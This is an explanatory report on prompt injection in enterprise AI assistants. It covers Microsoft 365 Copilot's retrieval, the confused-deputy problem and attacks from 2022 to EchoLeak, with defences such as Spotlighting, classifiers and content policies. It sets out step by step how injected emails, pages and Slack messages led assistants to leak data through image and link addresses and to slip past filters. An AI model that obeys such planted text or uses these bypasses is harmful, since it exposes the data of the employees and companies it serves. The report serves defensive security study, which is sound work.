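# Prompt injection as a source of privilege escalation and data exposure in enterprise AI assistants

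## How an enterprise assistant gets its access, and how a message can borrow it

An enterprise assistant is an AI system that answers questions and acts for an employee, using company data the employee is allowed to access. A widely used example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. These assistants are useful because they can search a person's mail, files and chats and build an answer from what they find. Some of that material comes from outside the company, since anyone can send an employee an email.

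In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in the text that a language model processes, and the model follows them. If an outsider's email contains such instructions, an employee's assistant may act on them with the employee's permissions and send company data out. Researchers first reported prompt injection in 2022, and in June 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw of this kind in Copilot. Security specialists often call the result privilege escalation, which usually means gaining rights that nobody granted, although in these attacks nobody steals a password and every access check passes.

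### One request, step by step

Suppose a purchasing manager asks Copilot about the status of a packaging supplier's contract. Before sending the question to the language model, Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that programs use to access a company's Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft calls this step grounding in its description of Copilot's architecture. The search might return the draft contract, a chat with the legal department and last month's emails from the supplier. Copilot adds this text to the question, sends the combined prompt to the model, and returns the model's answer to the manager. Engineers call the general method retrieval-augmented generation.

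The search runs with the manager's permissions. If she may not open the payroll folder, Copilot cannot open it for her, and Microsoft stresses that running inside a company's Microsoft 365 environment does not let Copilot see everything there. This addresses the concern that a curious colleague might use the assistant to pry. But the rule depends on who is asking, regardless of who wrote the text that Copilot retrieves. The supplier's email is in the manager's mailbox, so she may read it and Copilot may retrieve it.

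Someone with no account at the company can exploit this. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports on a flaw through which one email could make Copilot leak company data. It notes that only employees can use Copilot, but that its connection to Graph exposes it to threats from outside. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the same flaw, describes an attacker who has no inside access and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee who occasionally uses it.

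Many assistants can also act through tools, which are functions for jobs such as searching a mailbox, reading a file or sending a message. The developer gives the model descriptions of the tools, and the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The program around the model runs the tool and feeds the result back into the model's input, where it can affect the next step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat the tool call as the point where security is decided, because that is where generated text becomes an action. A tool is privileged if the assistant can use it to read protected data, change something or send something out. The program carries out the model's requests with the employee's rights, so anyone who can influence the text the model writes can influence what is done with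 those rights.

### Instructions and data in one block

When the model starts on the manager's question, its input contains the developer's standing instructions, the question, the contract and the supplier's email. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term prompt injection, described such inputs as "glued together" into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

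Willison named the attack after SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models allow no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that operation doesn't distinguish instructions from quotations. He doubts that anyone will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

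Developers wrap each part of the text in tags that give its role, such as system (the developer), user or tool output. They train models to rank the developer's text above the user's and to treat tool output as information only. Two studies from 2026 looked at what these tags achieve.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role a model internally assigns to a passage. They put identical text inside different role tags and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then relabelled messages from real users as tool output. Across four open models, the classifiers still scored these messages at 76% to 88% as user text and never above 20% as tool output, so the wording affected the assigned role more than the tag did. In a further test, an agent, meaning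 a model that works through a task with tools, summarised web pages in which the researchers had hidden a command to give away a file. They varied the framing around the command over 1,000 attempts. The success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers rated the command least like user text to 70% when they rated it most like user text. Because the command itself never changed, this is fairly good evidence that role confusion helps to cause the failure, though the classifiers covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may keep roles apart better.

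*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on instructions that could not all be followed, such as rival rules for naming the fields in a file, and varied only where each instruction appeared. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When the same instructions arrived in separate messages, that fell to 23% to 63%. In most conflicts, every Qwen model followed later instructions over a policy at the start of the system message, the slot meant for the developer, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually upheld the policy when they acted at all. Fewer than 3% of replies mentioned the conflict. None of these tests were attacks, and results differed widely between model families, so a company cannot use the figures to estimate how often a hostile email would succeed.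 They do show that models settle conflicts between instructions partly by the order in which they appear, which has nothing to do with authority.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the assistant reads while serving someone else, and the assistant follows them. Microsoft's July 2025 account of its defences lists web pages, emails, shared documents, tool output and plain text files as possible carriers. The instructions may be hidden from human readers, but they don't have to be. Indirect injection is the form that threatens an enterprise assistant, because it lets a stranger give the assistant instructions within an employee's session.

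It would be convenient to define the attack as any instruction in outside text, but that is too broad. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The recipe's author is a stranger and the line about the oven temperature is an instruction, yet following it is what the user wanted. Their definition therefore has two conditions. Take an action *a* and the inputs that worked as instructions for it. Indirect injection has occurred if

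- at least one of those inputs came from a source outside the set of authenticated sources, and
- *H*(*a*) = 0, where *H* equals 1 if the action serves the user's task and 0 if it does not.

Baking at the stated temperature meets only the first condition, while emailing out the customer list when the employee asked for a summary meets both. So a filter that sees the message but not the employee's task lacks part of what it needs to tell an attack from an ordinary request.

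Another example from Siu and colleagues shows a gap in their definition. The user asks the agent to order ingredients, and text on the recipe page tells it which payment card to use. Siu and colleagues count this as a breach because only the user should choose the card. But they also accept that paying serves the task, so *H* = 1 and their formal test allows the action. The test would also allow an attack in which an outsider changes the details of a task the employee requested, such as the account number on an invoice.

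### The confused deputy

The standard account of a program that misuses its authority for somebody else, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), is much older than language models. It tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, was stored in a system directory. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff also wanted it to record statistics in the system directory, so they gave it a licence to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

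The access check worked as designed, since the compiler was allowed to write there and had made the request. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have none to give.

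A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and can be tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the same threat in words that fit Copilot and the supplier's email well: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Siu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an agent with more access than its own user, as when an employee who may not see salaries gets them by asking an agent that can. Copilot's permission rule is meant to prevent that, but it does not stop an outsider from exploiting the access of an employee who is entitled to the data.

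Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler by making it state whose authority it was using each time it acted. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because programmers have nowhere to make that repair reliably. The model receives the employee's instructions and the attacker's in the same text.

### Escalation without a failed check

Whether the attack counts as privilege escalation depends on whose privileges are considered. The manager could already read the contract, and the assistant had the same access she did. The outsider had no access before the attack and ended up with the contract. Reddy and Gujral have the outsider in mind when they call EchoLeak privilege escalation across trust boundaries. Ravia compares it to a familiar weakness of Unix systems, in which a program with few rights reaches protected resources through a setuid program, which runs with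 its owner's rights instead of the caller's. Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak, coined the term "scope violation" for untrusted content that makes a model draw on trusted data without the user's consent.

Surapani and colleagues explain why checking the employee's permissions misses this. They distinguish between a record of who holds authority and who delegated it, and a record of where content came from and where it may go. An inbox belongs in both, because the employee may open it and strangers can put text in it. The permission check uses only the first record.

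The phrase "privilege escalation" has other uses too, and they call for different remedies. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, August 2026) divides an injection into seven components, one of which is privilege escalation, and observes that the literature uses the phrase in two senses. The first is bypassing refusals, usually called jailbreaking. The attacker gets the model to produce something that its training or its developer's instructions forbid, for instance by asking it to play a role. This alone gives no access to new files. The second is abusing access that the assistant already has. Here there may be no refusal to overcome, since searching mail and writing up the results is the assistant's normal work. McHugh puts EchoLeak in this second class, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests would have little reason to refuse it.

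McHugh also describes the inheritance of further permissions under abuse of existing access, but doesn't label it separately. An attack can use permissions in the operating system or in connected services to reach beyond the place where it entered, as when a calendar invitation led to control of smart-home devices and surveillance through Zoom. Inherited permissions deserve separate treatment in practice, because a company could review every document its assistant can open and still overlook what the assistant can reach through another program.

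*Delegation Without Trust* categorizes these attacks differently. It lists the confused deputy separately from injections that make an agent acquire or use permissions beyond what its task requires. An email that makes the assistant open personnel files while answering a question about packaging would fit both categories, so two incident reports that mention privilege escalation may describe different failures.

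### How much a message can expose

Let *D* be everything the purchasing manager is allowed to read, say 40,000 emails, files and chats. The outsider isn't allowed to read any of it. To answer the manager's question, the assistant loads a subset *C* of *D*, perhaps a dozen items. The attack can start only if the outsider's email is in *C*.

If the injection can affect only what the model does with text already loaded, it can expose at most *C*. The contents of *C* depend on the manager's question and are not chosen by the attacker, so a question about contracts puts contract terms at risk and one about redundancies puts names at risk. EchoLeak was a case of this kind. Ravia's list of what could have leaked covers whatever was in Copilot's context: the chat history, material fetched from Graph, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation.

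If the model can run searches itself, the injection can trigger one that loads a second subset, and then trigger more. The attacker can then obtain the union *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ *C*₃ and so on, which may come to include anything in *D* that the search tool can find. Microsoft also describes this pattern, with an injection that makes the model find particular documents the user can open and then send them out. Limits on the number of searches, or on how much data can leave at once, would slow the attacker down. But whether the attacker can reach a dozen items or 40,000 depends on one design decision, which is whether outside text can influence what the assistant looks up. Inherited permissions could also let the attacker reach beyond *D*.

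In all of these searches, the access check tests whether an item *x* belongs to *D*, and it always does. A check on the data's destination would catch the leak. Siu and colleagues require that, for every source *s* of the data and every destination *s*′, the pair (*s*, *s*′) appear in a list of permitted flows. Under this condition, the contract may go to the manager's screen but not to the outsider's server, even though the manager has the right to read it.

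A leak therefore needs a way in for untrusted content, access to protected data, and an exit route by which the data can reach the attacker. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Exit routes are easy to overlook because many of them do not look like sending anything. Microsoft's list includes links and images whose addresses carry the data, tool calls that write to a public place, and the fact that a tool ran, if the attacker can observe it. Removing any part of the trifecta prevents the leak, although an assistant with no exit route can still follow an outsider's instructions to delete a file or give its user a false answer. An assistant that could not read outside mail or company files would be of little use to the purchasing manager, so vendors have mostly worked on the exit routes. In June 2025, Willison looked back at more than a dozen such flaws in commercial products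 and found that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the exit route.

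## First leaks and first defences, 2022 to 2024

Early examples of prompt injection were pranks on programs that had no access to private files. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples of asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to translate English text into French. The text included an instruction to ignore that request and print a joke phrase, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 still printed the phrase.

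The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He considered it a security flaw because companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president. Willison hoped OpenAI would let developers send instructions and data separately, as they can with parameterised database queries. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted the two separately and still obeyed instructions in the data. By April 2023, Willison thought the separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models.

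Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, argued that a filter that stops 99% of attacks only delays an attacker, since anyone who can write a sentence can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack until it works, should need fewer attempts. Willison added that developers would have to repeat their testing for every new version of the model. If the filter is itself a model, an attacker can inject instructions into it too. Marco Buono demonstrated this that same month with an injection that also successfully instructed the detecting model to report nothing.

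### Instructions the user never wrote

Those were all direct injections. Five months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection and demonstrated the attack. They built mock assistants that could search the web, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. In one test, an incoming email made the model look up the user's contacts and forward the email to them, so that their assistants might read it and do the same. In another, the model saved part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the last conversation, and then the attack resumed.

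They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, which could read the user's open page through a sidebar in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in parts of a page that browsers do not display, and Bing Chat followed them, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. In one test, the instructions were to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion, but they did not specify which topics to discuss. With a researcher playing the user, the chatbot moved from tomorrow's weather to the user's job as a journalist, and later offered a link whose address contained a scrambled version of the name.

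Bing Chat already ended a session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but the same prompts worked when they came from a web page, apparently because the filter did not check material from outside the chat. Greshake and colleagues doubted that extending the filter to such material would be enough. A simple filtering model that was not trained to follow instructions could not be hijacked by an injected prompt, but it might miss a disguised one. A more capable model might detect the disguised prompt and then follow its instructions.

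Their study demonstrates attacks but does not report success rates. The researchers used mock tools that returned prepared content, had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, and found that an attack on a code-completion assistant was much weaker inside larger programs. Still, many of the attacks worked as first drafted, even with spelling mistakes, which suggests that an attacker would need little skill.

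### The image leak

The earlier attack on Bing Chat depended on the chatbot persuading the user to reveal a name and then open a link. In April 2023 two researchers described a leak that needed no click. Roman Samoilenko found it in ChatGPT, and Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported it in Bing Chat to Microsoft.

The leak depends on how chat pages display answers. A model writes its answer in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures, and the chat page converts this into a web page. When the answer contains a picture, the browser fetches it from the address that the model wrote. The attack then runs as follows:

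1. The injected text tells the model to take something from its context, such as the conversation so far, and put it into the address of a picture on the attacker's server.
2. The chat page formats the answer, and the browser requests the picture.
3. The request contains the whole address, so the attacker can read the data in the server's log.

The image can be a single pixel. The browser loads it automatically, as it does any other image, without the model calling a tool or sending a message.

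Samoilenko's version still relied on a trick to get the instructions in. A script on the attacker's website added them to any text that a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted both into ChatGPT (Willison, 2023, *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). Rehberger needed only a comment or an advertisement containing the instructions on a page that the user discussed with Bing Chat. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* demonstrates an attack in which the instructions did nothing for two turns of the conversation, then made the chatbot leak a summary of the page and a secret printed further down. This was a zero-click attack because the victim only had to use the assistant normally. A one-click attack also needs the victim to open a link.

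Vendors responded differently. Rehberger reported the Bing Chat flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had fixed it. According to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, Anthropic mitigated the same flaw in Claude, while OpenAI at first declined to fix it in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to act in December 2023. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* also lists Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM as products with the same flaw. GitHub responded by no longer displaying images from untrusted sites. By the end of 2024, Rehberger had published a paper documenting his exploits against products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google (Rehberger, 2024).

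### Microsoft 365 Copilot: one email finds another

In the Bing Chat demonstration, the attacker could take only what was on the page and in the conversation. Rehberger showed with Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2024 that an attacker could take much more from an assistant with a search tool.

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack that begins when an employee asks Copilot about an email or shared document containing an attacker's instructions. Copilot follows them and, without asking for approval, searches the employee's mailbox for another message. It then writes that message's contents into the address of a link, using Unicode characters that do not show on screen, a technique Rehberger calls ASCII smuggling. The link looks ordinary, and opening it sends the message to the attacker's server. Rehberger used the attack to obtain sales figures and one-time Slack login codes.

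The attacker's text determined what Copilot looked up, so anything the search could find in the employee's mail and files was at risk. The attacker could also write the instructions to take effect only when a particular person used Copilot.

Rehberger reported the hidden characters alone to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He replied that they would matter more as part of a longer attack, and on 10 February he submitted a complete attack that leaked sales data. Microsoft opened a case three days later and in April asked for time until the end of May to prepare a fix. By July the attack no longer worked. Rehberger had recommended that Copilot stop displaying hidden characters, stop calling tools automatically and preferably stop showing clickable links. Copilot seemed to have stopped including links in its answers, but Microsoft did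 not tell him what it had changed when he asked. Copilot still followed injected instructions when he published his account in August.

### Slack AI: a message in a channel nobody joined

Slack AI answers questions by searching messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that someone with an account in a company's Slack workspace could steal text from private channels they did not belong to.

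PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a test in which a developer had stored an API key (a password that one program uses to access another) in a private channel. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted instructions there. Slack AI searched every public channel, including those the developer had never joined. When the developer asked for the key, Slack AI retrieved both the private message and the attacker's, and replied with what looked like an error message and a link for logging in again. The link's address contained the key. Slack AI cited only the private channel as a source, so the developer could not easily tell where the link had come from.

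PromptArmor reported this on 14 August. On 19 August Slack judged the evidence insufficient and replied that all members of a workspace can search its public channels, calling this "intended behavior". The reply was accurate but did not address PromptArmor's complaint, which was about what the public message could make Slack AI do with private ones. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the flaw as a way to "phish users for certain data" under very limited circumstances, and said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

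The attacker was a member of the workspace, perhaps a junior colleague or a contractor. Untrusted content therefore includes text from people inside a company who have no authority over the assistant. Slack AI began to search uploaded files on the day of PromptArmor's report. PromptArmor had finished its tests before this change, but thought it highly likely that an outsider could now attack through a PDF that an employee downloaded and then uploaded to Slack.

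### Spotlighting: marking what came from outside

A developer can intervene in these attacks at two points, before the model follows the injected instructions or before the data leaves. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) worked on the first. They tested three versions of Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can tell it apart from the instructions it should follow. In each version, the developer explains the marking to the model and tells it not to obey anything in the marked text.

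- **Delimiting** places a special symbol before the outside text and another after it.
- **Datamarking** puts a special character throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into another representation, such as base64, which writes data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model has to decode it while doing its task.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each containing a variation of an order to forget earlier instructions and reply with a single keyword. They gave these to three OpenAI models, including the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the entire answer.

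When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the document with no defence, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the text barely helped. Delimiting cut the success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the document, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. With GPT-4 and datamarking, 1.0% of the question-answering attacks succeeded.

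Hines and colleagues summarise these results as a fall from above 50% to below 2%, a figure that Microsoft repeated when it later added Spotlighting to its developer service. Only encoding brought GPT-3.5-Turbo below 2%. But encoding also made the model much worse at ordinary language tasks, so it may have resisted some attacks because it had trouble reading the documents. The researchers advised against using encoding with such models. GPT-4 coped with base64 encoding on most tasks. Datamarking did not measurably reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four standard tests.

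The attacks in this experiment were also easy ones, because the attackers had not adapted them to the defence. Hines and colleagues separately considered what an attacker who knew the developer's instructions might do. Such an attacker could defeat delimiting by writing the closing symbol into the email, so they did not recommend delimiting. An attack written without spaces would escape datamarking that marks only spaces. They suggested placing the marks at random positions and generating a new mark for every request. If the mark is a string of *k* characters from a set of *N*, an attacker guesses it with probability 1/*N*ᵏ, or about one in 312 million for five characters from a set of 50. If the encoding is a simple letter-substitution cipher, an attacker can write a message that the cipher turns into a readable command.

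Attackers can also beat Spotlighting without guessing the mark. Hines and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know why the method works. They compared it to early telephone networks, which sent control signals as tones on the same line as the voices. Using frequencies outside those of speech prevented accidental interference, but hobbyists could still imitate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. The researchers saw no straightforward way to do this with existing language models.

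A year later, Google researchers offered a less favourable explanation in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). They tested a version of the defence that inserted a marker into every email at intervals of eight characters. Their experiments indicated that it worked mainly by breaking up the wording that triggers the model, and less by showing the model where the text came from. If that is right, the 2024 result depended heavily on the test documents, which all used a stock form of attack. A message phrased like normal business correspondence might have fewer trigger words to break up.

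### Classifiers: looking for commands that are out of place

An injection classifier is a separate model that tries to detect and block injected instructions. Microsoft sells one to developers as part of Prompt Shields. It also uses them in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where it calls them cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA) classifiers. The first version of Prompt Shields, in November 2023, examined only what users typed. In March 2024, Microsoft announced that Prompt Shields would also examine documents (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*).

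Microsoft trained the classifier on known injection techniques and continues to update it. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the company trained and tested it specifically on eight languages, and quality may vary in others. The classifier checks documents for commands to steal or falsify data, commit fraud, spread malware, gain access to systems or make the assistant unusable. These categories closely match the threats that Greshake and colleagues listed in 2023. The classifier also checks for the usual jailbreak methods, such as role-play and encoded text.

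In Microsoft's developer service, the classifier can check both the input before it reaches the model and what a tool returns. The developer chooses whether a detection blocks the request or only adds a note to the record. If there are too many false alarms, Microsoft suggests switching from blocking to notes or exempting trusted sources. Either change can let more attacks through, because a note doesn't stop a detected attack and an exempted source may contain text from a stranger.

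Zarfati explained why documents are harder to check than user messages. A jailbreak is often recognisable from its wording, such as an instruction to discard the model's rules. An indirect injection may be a polite request to find recent important emails and forward them to an address. The employee could innocently type the same request, and it is an attack only because an outsider wrote it. The classifier therefore looks for commands that are "out of place", but ordinary emails often contain requests too. Tests from 2024 onwards measured how often such classifiers fail.

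### Checking where the data can go

Link removal and a content security policy check different things, but both act after the model has written its answer, so neither has to recognise an injection.

In link removal, the assistant's own software searches the answer for links and checks their destinations against a list. Willison (2025) reports that Copilot would show links only to approved internal targets. This can stop a one-click leak like the one Rehberger demonstrated, provided the software recognises every way of writing a link.

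A content security policy is a list, sent with a web page, of the sites from which the browser may load material. Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* uses the example of Google's Bard chatbot, whose policy allowed pictures mainly from Google's servers. The browser enforces the list however the model phrases its answer. Rehberger concluded that such a policy was at least part of Microsoft's 2023 fix for Bing Chat, because the page now accepted pictures only from a few Microsoft addresses. Restricting where pictures load from does not cover links that the user opens, so an assistant also needs a control on links.

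Both lists name destinations, and neither control checks whether an address contains private data. Bard had this gap when Google connected it to users' email and documents in September 2023. Rehberger soon used a Google document to make Bard write a picture address containing part of the conversation. The policy blocked pictures from his own server but accepted any address in Google's main domains, where customers can run small programs through a service called Apps Script. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how he wrote one that saved whatever it received. The browser sent it the data because the address belonged to a Google site. Google confirmed a fix within a month. The policy had not changed and pictures still appeared, so Rehberger inferred that Google was now filtering out addresses with data in them. The same mistake was still causing leaks in January 2026, when Willison's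 *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (2026) reported on an email assistant whose policy allowed a Google site where anyone can create a form that stores what it receives.

OpenAI tried to close this gap by checking the full address. In the first version, described in Willison (2023), *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, ChatGPT's web page used an OpenAI service to check whether a picture was safe before displaying it. Rehberger found ways around the check, and for a time the phone and Mac apps lacked it. In a later version, ChatGPT could freely open an address only if OpenAI's web crawler had already found it or the user had typed it. This would block an address that the model had just made up to hold someone's password. Some leakage remains possible, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. An attacker whose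 website has many known pages can assign a letter to each, so that the order in which the assistant visits them spells out the data. This method is slow, and blocking repeat visits would make it harder.

### Microsoft's case for layers

In its July 2025 account, Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic. Probabilistic defences, such as spotlighting and injection classifiers, make an attack less likely to succeed but may miss some instances. Deterministic defences, such as blocking a known way for data to leave, guarantee through the design of the system that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model does.

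Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but also uses non-deterministic ones because nobody has found a deterministic way to detect injections. Ken Archer, a product manager at Microsoft, describes connecting an assistant to a company's documents as a "fundamental trade-off" between usefulness and exposure (Ho, *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, December 2024).

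The strategy has three stages. First, the developer tries to prevent injections with carefully written instructions and Spotlighting. Second, Prompt Shields looks for injections that get past these measures and can alert the company's security staff. Third, Microsoft tries to keep any injection that gets past both stages from doing damage, and states that its approach "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections". Microsoft compares this to the protections in ordinary software that keep a memory bug from becoming a break-in. Companies can label sensitive files to keep Copilot from using them. Microsoft also blocks known ways of leaking data, and after Rehberger reported the image leak, it looked for related ones, such as untrusted links. Where neither detection nor blocking is enough, the employee must approve the action. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email,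 but the employee has to send it.

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If a classifier misses 5% of attacks and the model follows 10% of those it receives, the combined rate is 0.5% only if the two failures are independent. If Google's explanation of spotlighting is right, spotlighting and a classifier trained on known techniques may both do well against stock phrases and badly against ordinary prose, which would make the real rate higher. Blocking a route by which data can leave doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, but it covers only that route. Bard's policy reliably blocked images from unlisted sites, but the data left through a listed one. A broader guarantee would need a different design, such as the one Willison proposed in April 2023, which divided the work between two models.

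Microsoft counts the employee's own permissions as a further limit, but someone with years of email and access to shared folders can reach a lot of data. The approval rule covers only actions that change content or send it out, such as sending an email. In Rehberger's attack, Copilot searched the mailbox without asking for approval, and the employee's click on the link sent the data.

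## One email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data, January to June 2025

Rehberger's 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot worked only if the employee asked about the attacker's message and then clicked a link. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security startup Aim Security, found an attack that required neither. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. An outsider sent an employee one email, and when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, company data could go to the outsider's server.

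The attacker in Ravia's report for Aim Labs can email an employee from any address, but cannot use Copilot or see its answers. Reddy and Gujral add that the company's spam filter must let a plain text email through. The attacker also doesn't know what the employee will ask, or which documents Copilot will load to answer. Aim dealt with this by writing a request in the email for whatever was most sensitive in the model's context.

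### Getting the email into the prompt

An email has no effect on Copilot until a search brings it into the prompt, which in Ravia's account happens only when the employee asks a question that the email appears to match. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background and following the instructions it finds.

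Many assistants find matches with an embedding model, which converts a passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. If *E*(*q*) is the list for the question and *E*(*d*) the list for a stored passage, the system calculates their cosine similarity,

sim(*q*, *d*) = *E*(*q*) · *E*(*d*) / (|*E*(*q*)| |*E*(*d*)|),

and loads the passages with the highest scores. A short email on one subject will match only questions close to that subject. An attacker could research the company and guess what its staff ask, but Ravia expected this to work poorly.

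Aim instead wrote one long email that appeared to cover many routine workplace subjects and repeated the instructions in every part. Search systems often split long texts into passages and index each one separately, so different parts of the email could match different questions. Aim assumed, without knowing, that Copilot's search worked similarly, and Copilot did retrieve the email for questions on various topics.

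Ravia does not give a retrieval rate, though a low one could be enough. Suppose Copilot retrieves the email for one question in fifty and an employee asks it ten questions a day. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one retrieval in a five-day week is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, later measured how much this step matters. They added malicious text to 11 standard document collections and ran ordinary questions against them. Text that they had not prepared for retrieval never appeared in the results. When they added a short passage fitted to one chosen question, the search retrieved the text almost every time. This worked with eight different embedding models and cost as little as $0.21 per question. In one test, a group of agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised emails on a common subject, and a single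 prepared email made them reveal a server's login keys in over 80% of attempts.

The attacker in these tests had to choose the question in advance and be able to query the embedding model, which Aim could not do with Copilot. The results therefore don't show how often EchoLeak would have worked. They suggest that experiments that place the malicious text directly in the prompt skip the hardest step for an outsider.

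### Instructions addressed to a person

Microsoft's XPIA classifier checked the email for injected instructions and should have stopped it before it reached the model. The classifier relied on injected instructions looking different from ordinary business writing. Aim phrased the email as if its instructions were for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let it through.

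As Zarfati pointed out in 2024, a polite request can be an attack purely because of who wrote it, so the wording alone may not reveal it. Blocking every email that tells its reader to do something would also block much of the mail that employees want Copilot to summarise. Ravia considers detecting malicious emails inherently difficult but not impossible, and adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks for training classifiers.

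Embrace The Red had used this disguise in its 2023 attack on Google's Bard chatbot, presenting the instructions as a request from a legal department to everyone reading the document.

### From a link to an image

Once its instructions were in the prompt, Aim needed a way to send the data out. It first made Copilot write a link with the data in its address, but Copilot's filter removed links to outside sites before the employee could see them. The filter recognized only the usual Markdown notation for links, and the chat page still turned links in other Markdown notations into working ones. Aim could now get the data if the employee clicked the link. The filter also missed images written in these other notations, and because browsers load images automatically, Aim no longer needed the click.

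On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2025) thought Microsoft had forgotten the other notation. That is an ordinary programming error and has little to do with language models. A filter that ran after the chat page interpreted the Markdown would not need to handle every notation, because by then all links have the same form.

The content security policy still blocked the image, because the attacker's server was not on its list of permitted sites. But the policy could not stop a permitted site from forwarding data elsewhere. The list had more than two dozen entries, some of which covered every address under SharePoint, Microsoft's service for company sites and files, or under Teams. Aim searched these for a service that would pass a request on to another server. It found one in SharePoint, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found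 one in Teams that required no invitation and fetched content from any web address it received. The employee's browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the data.

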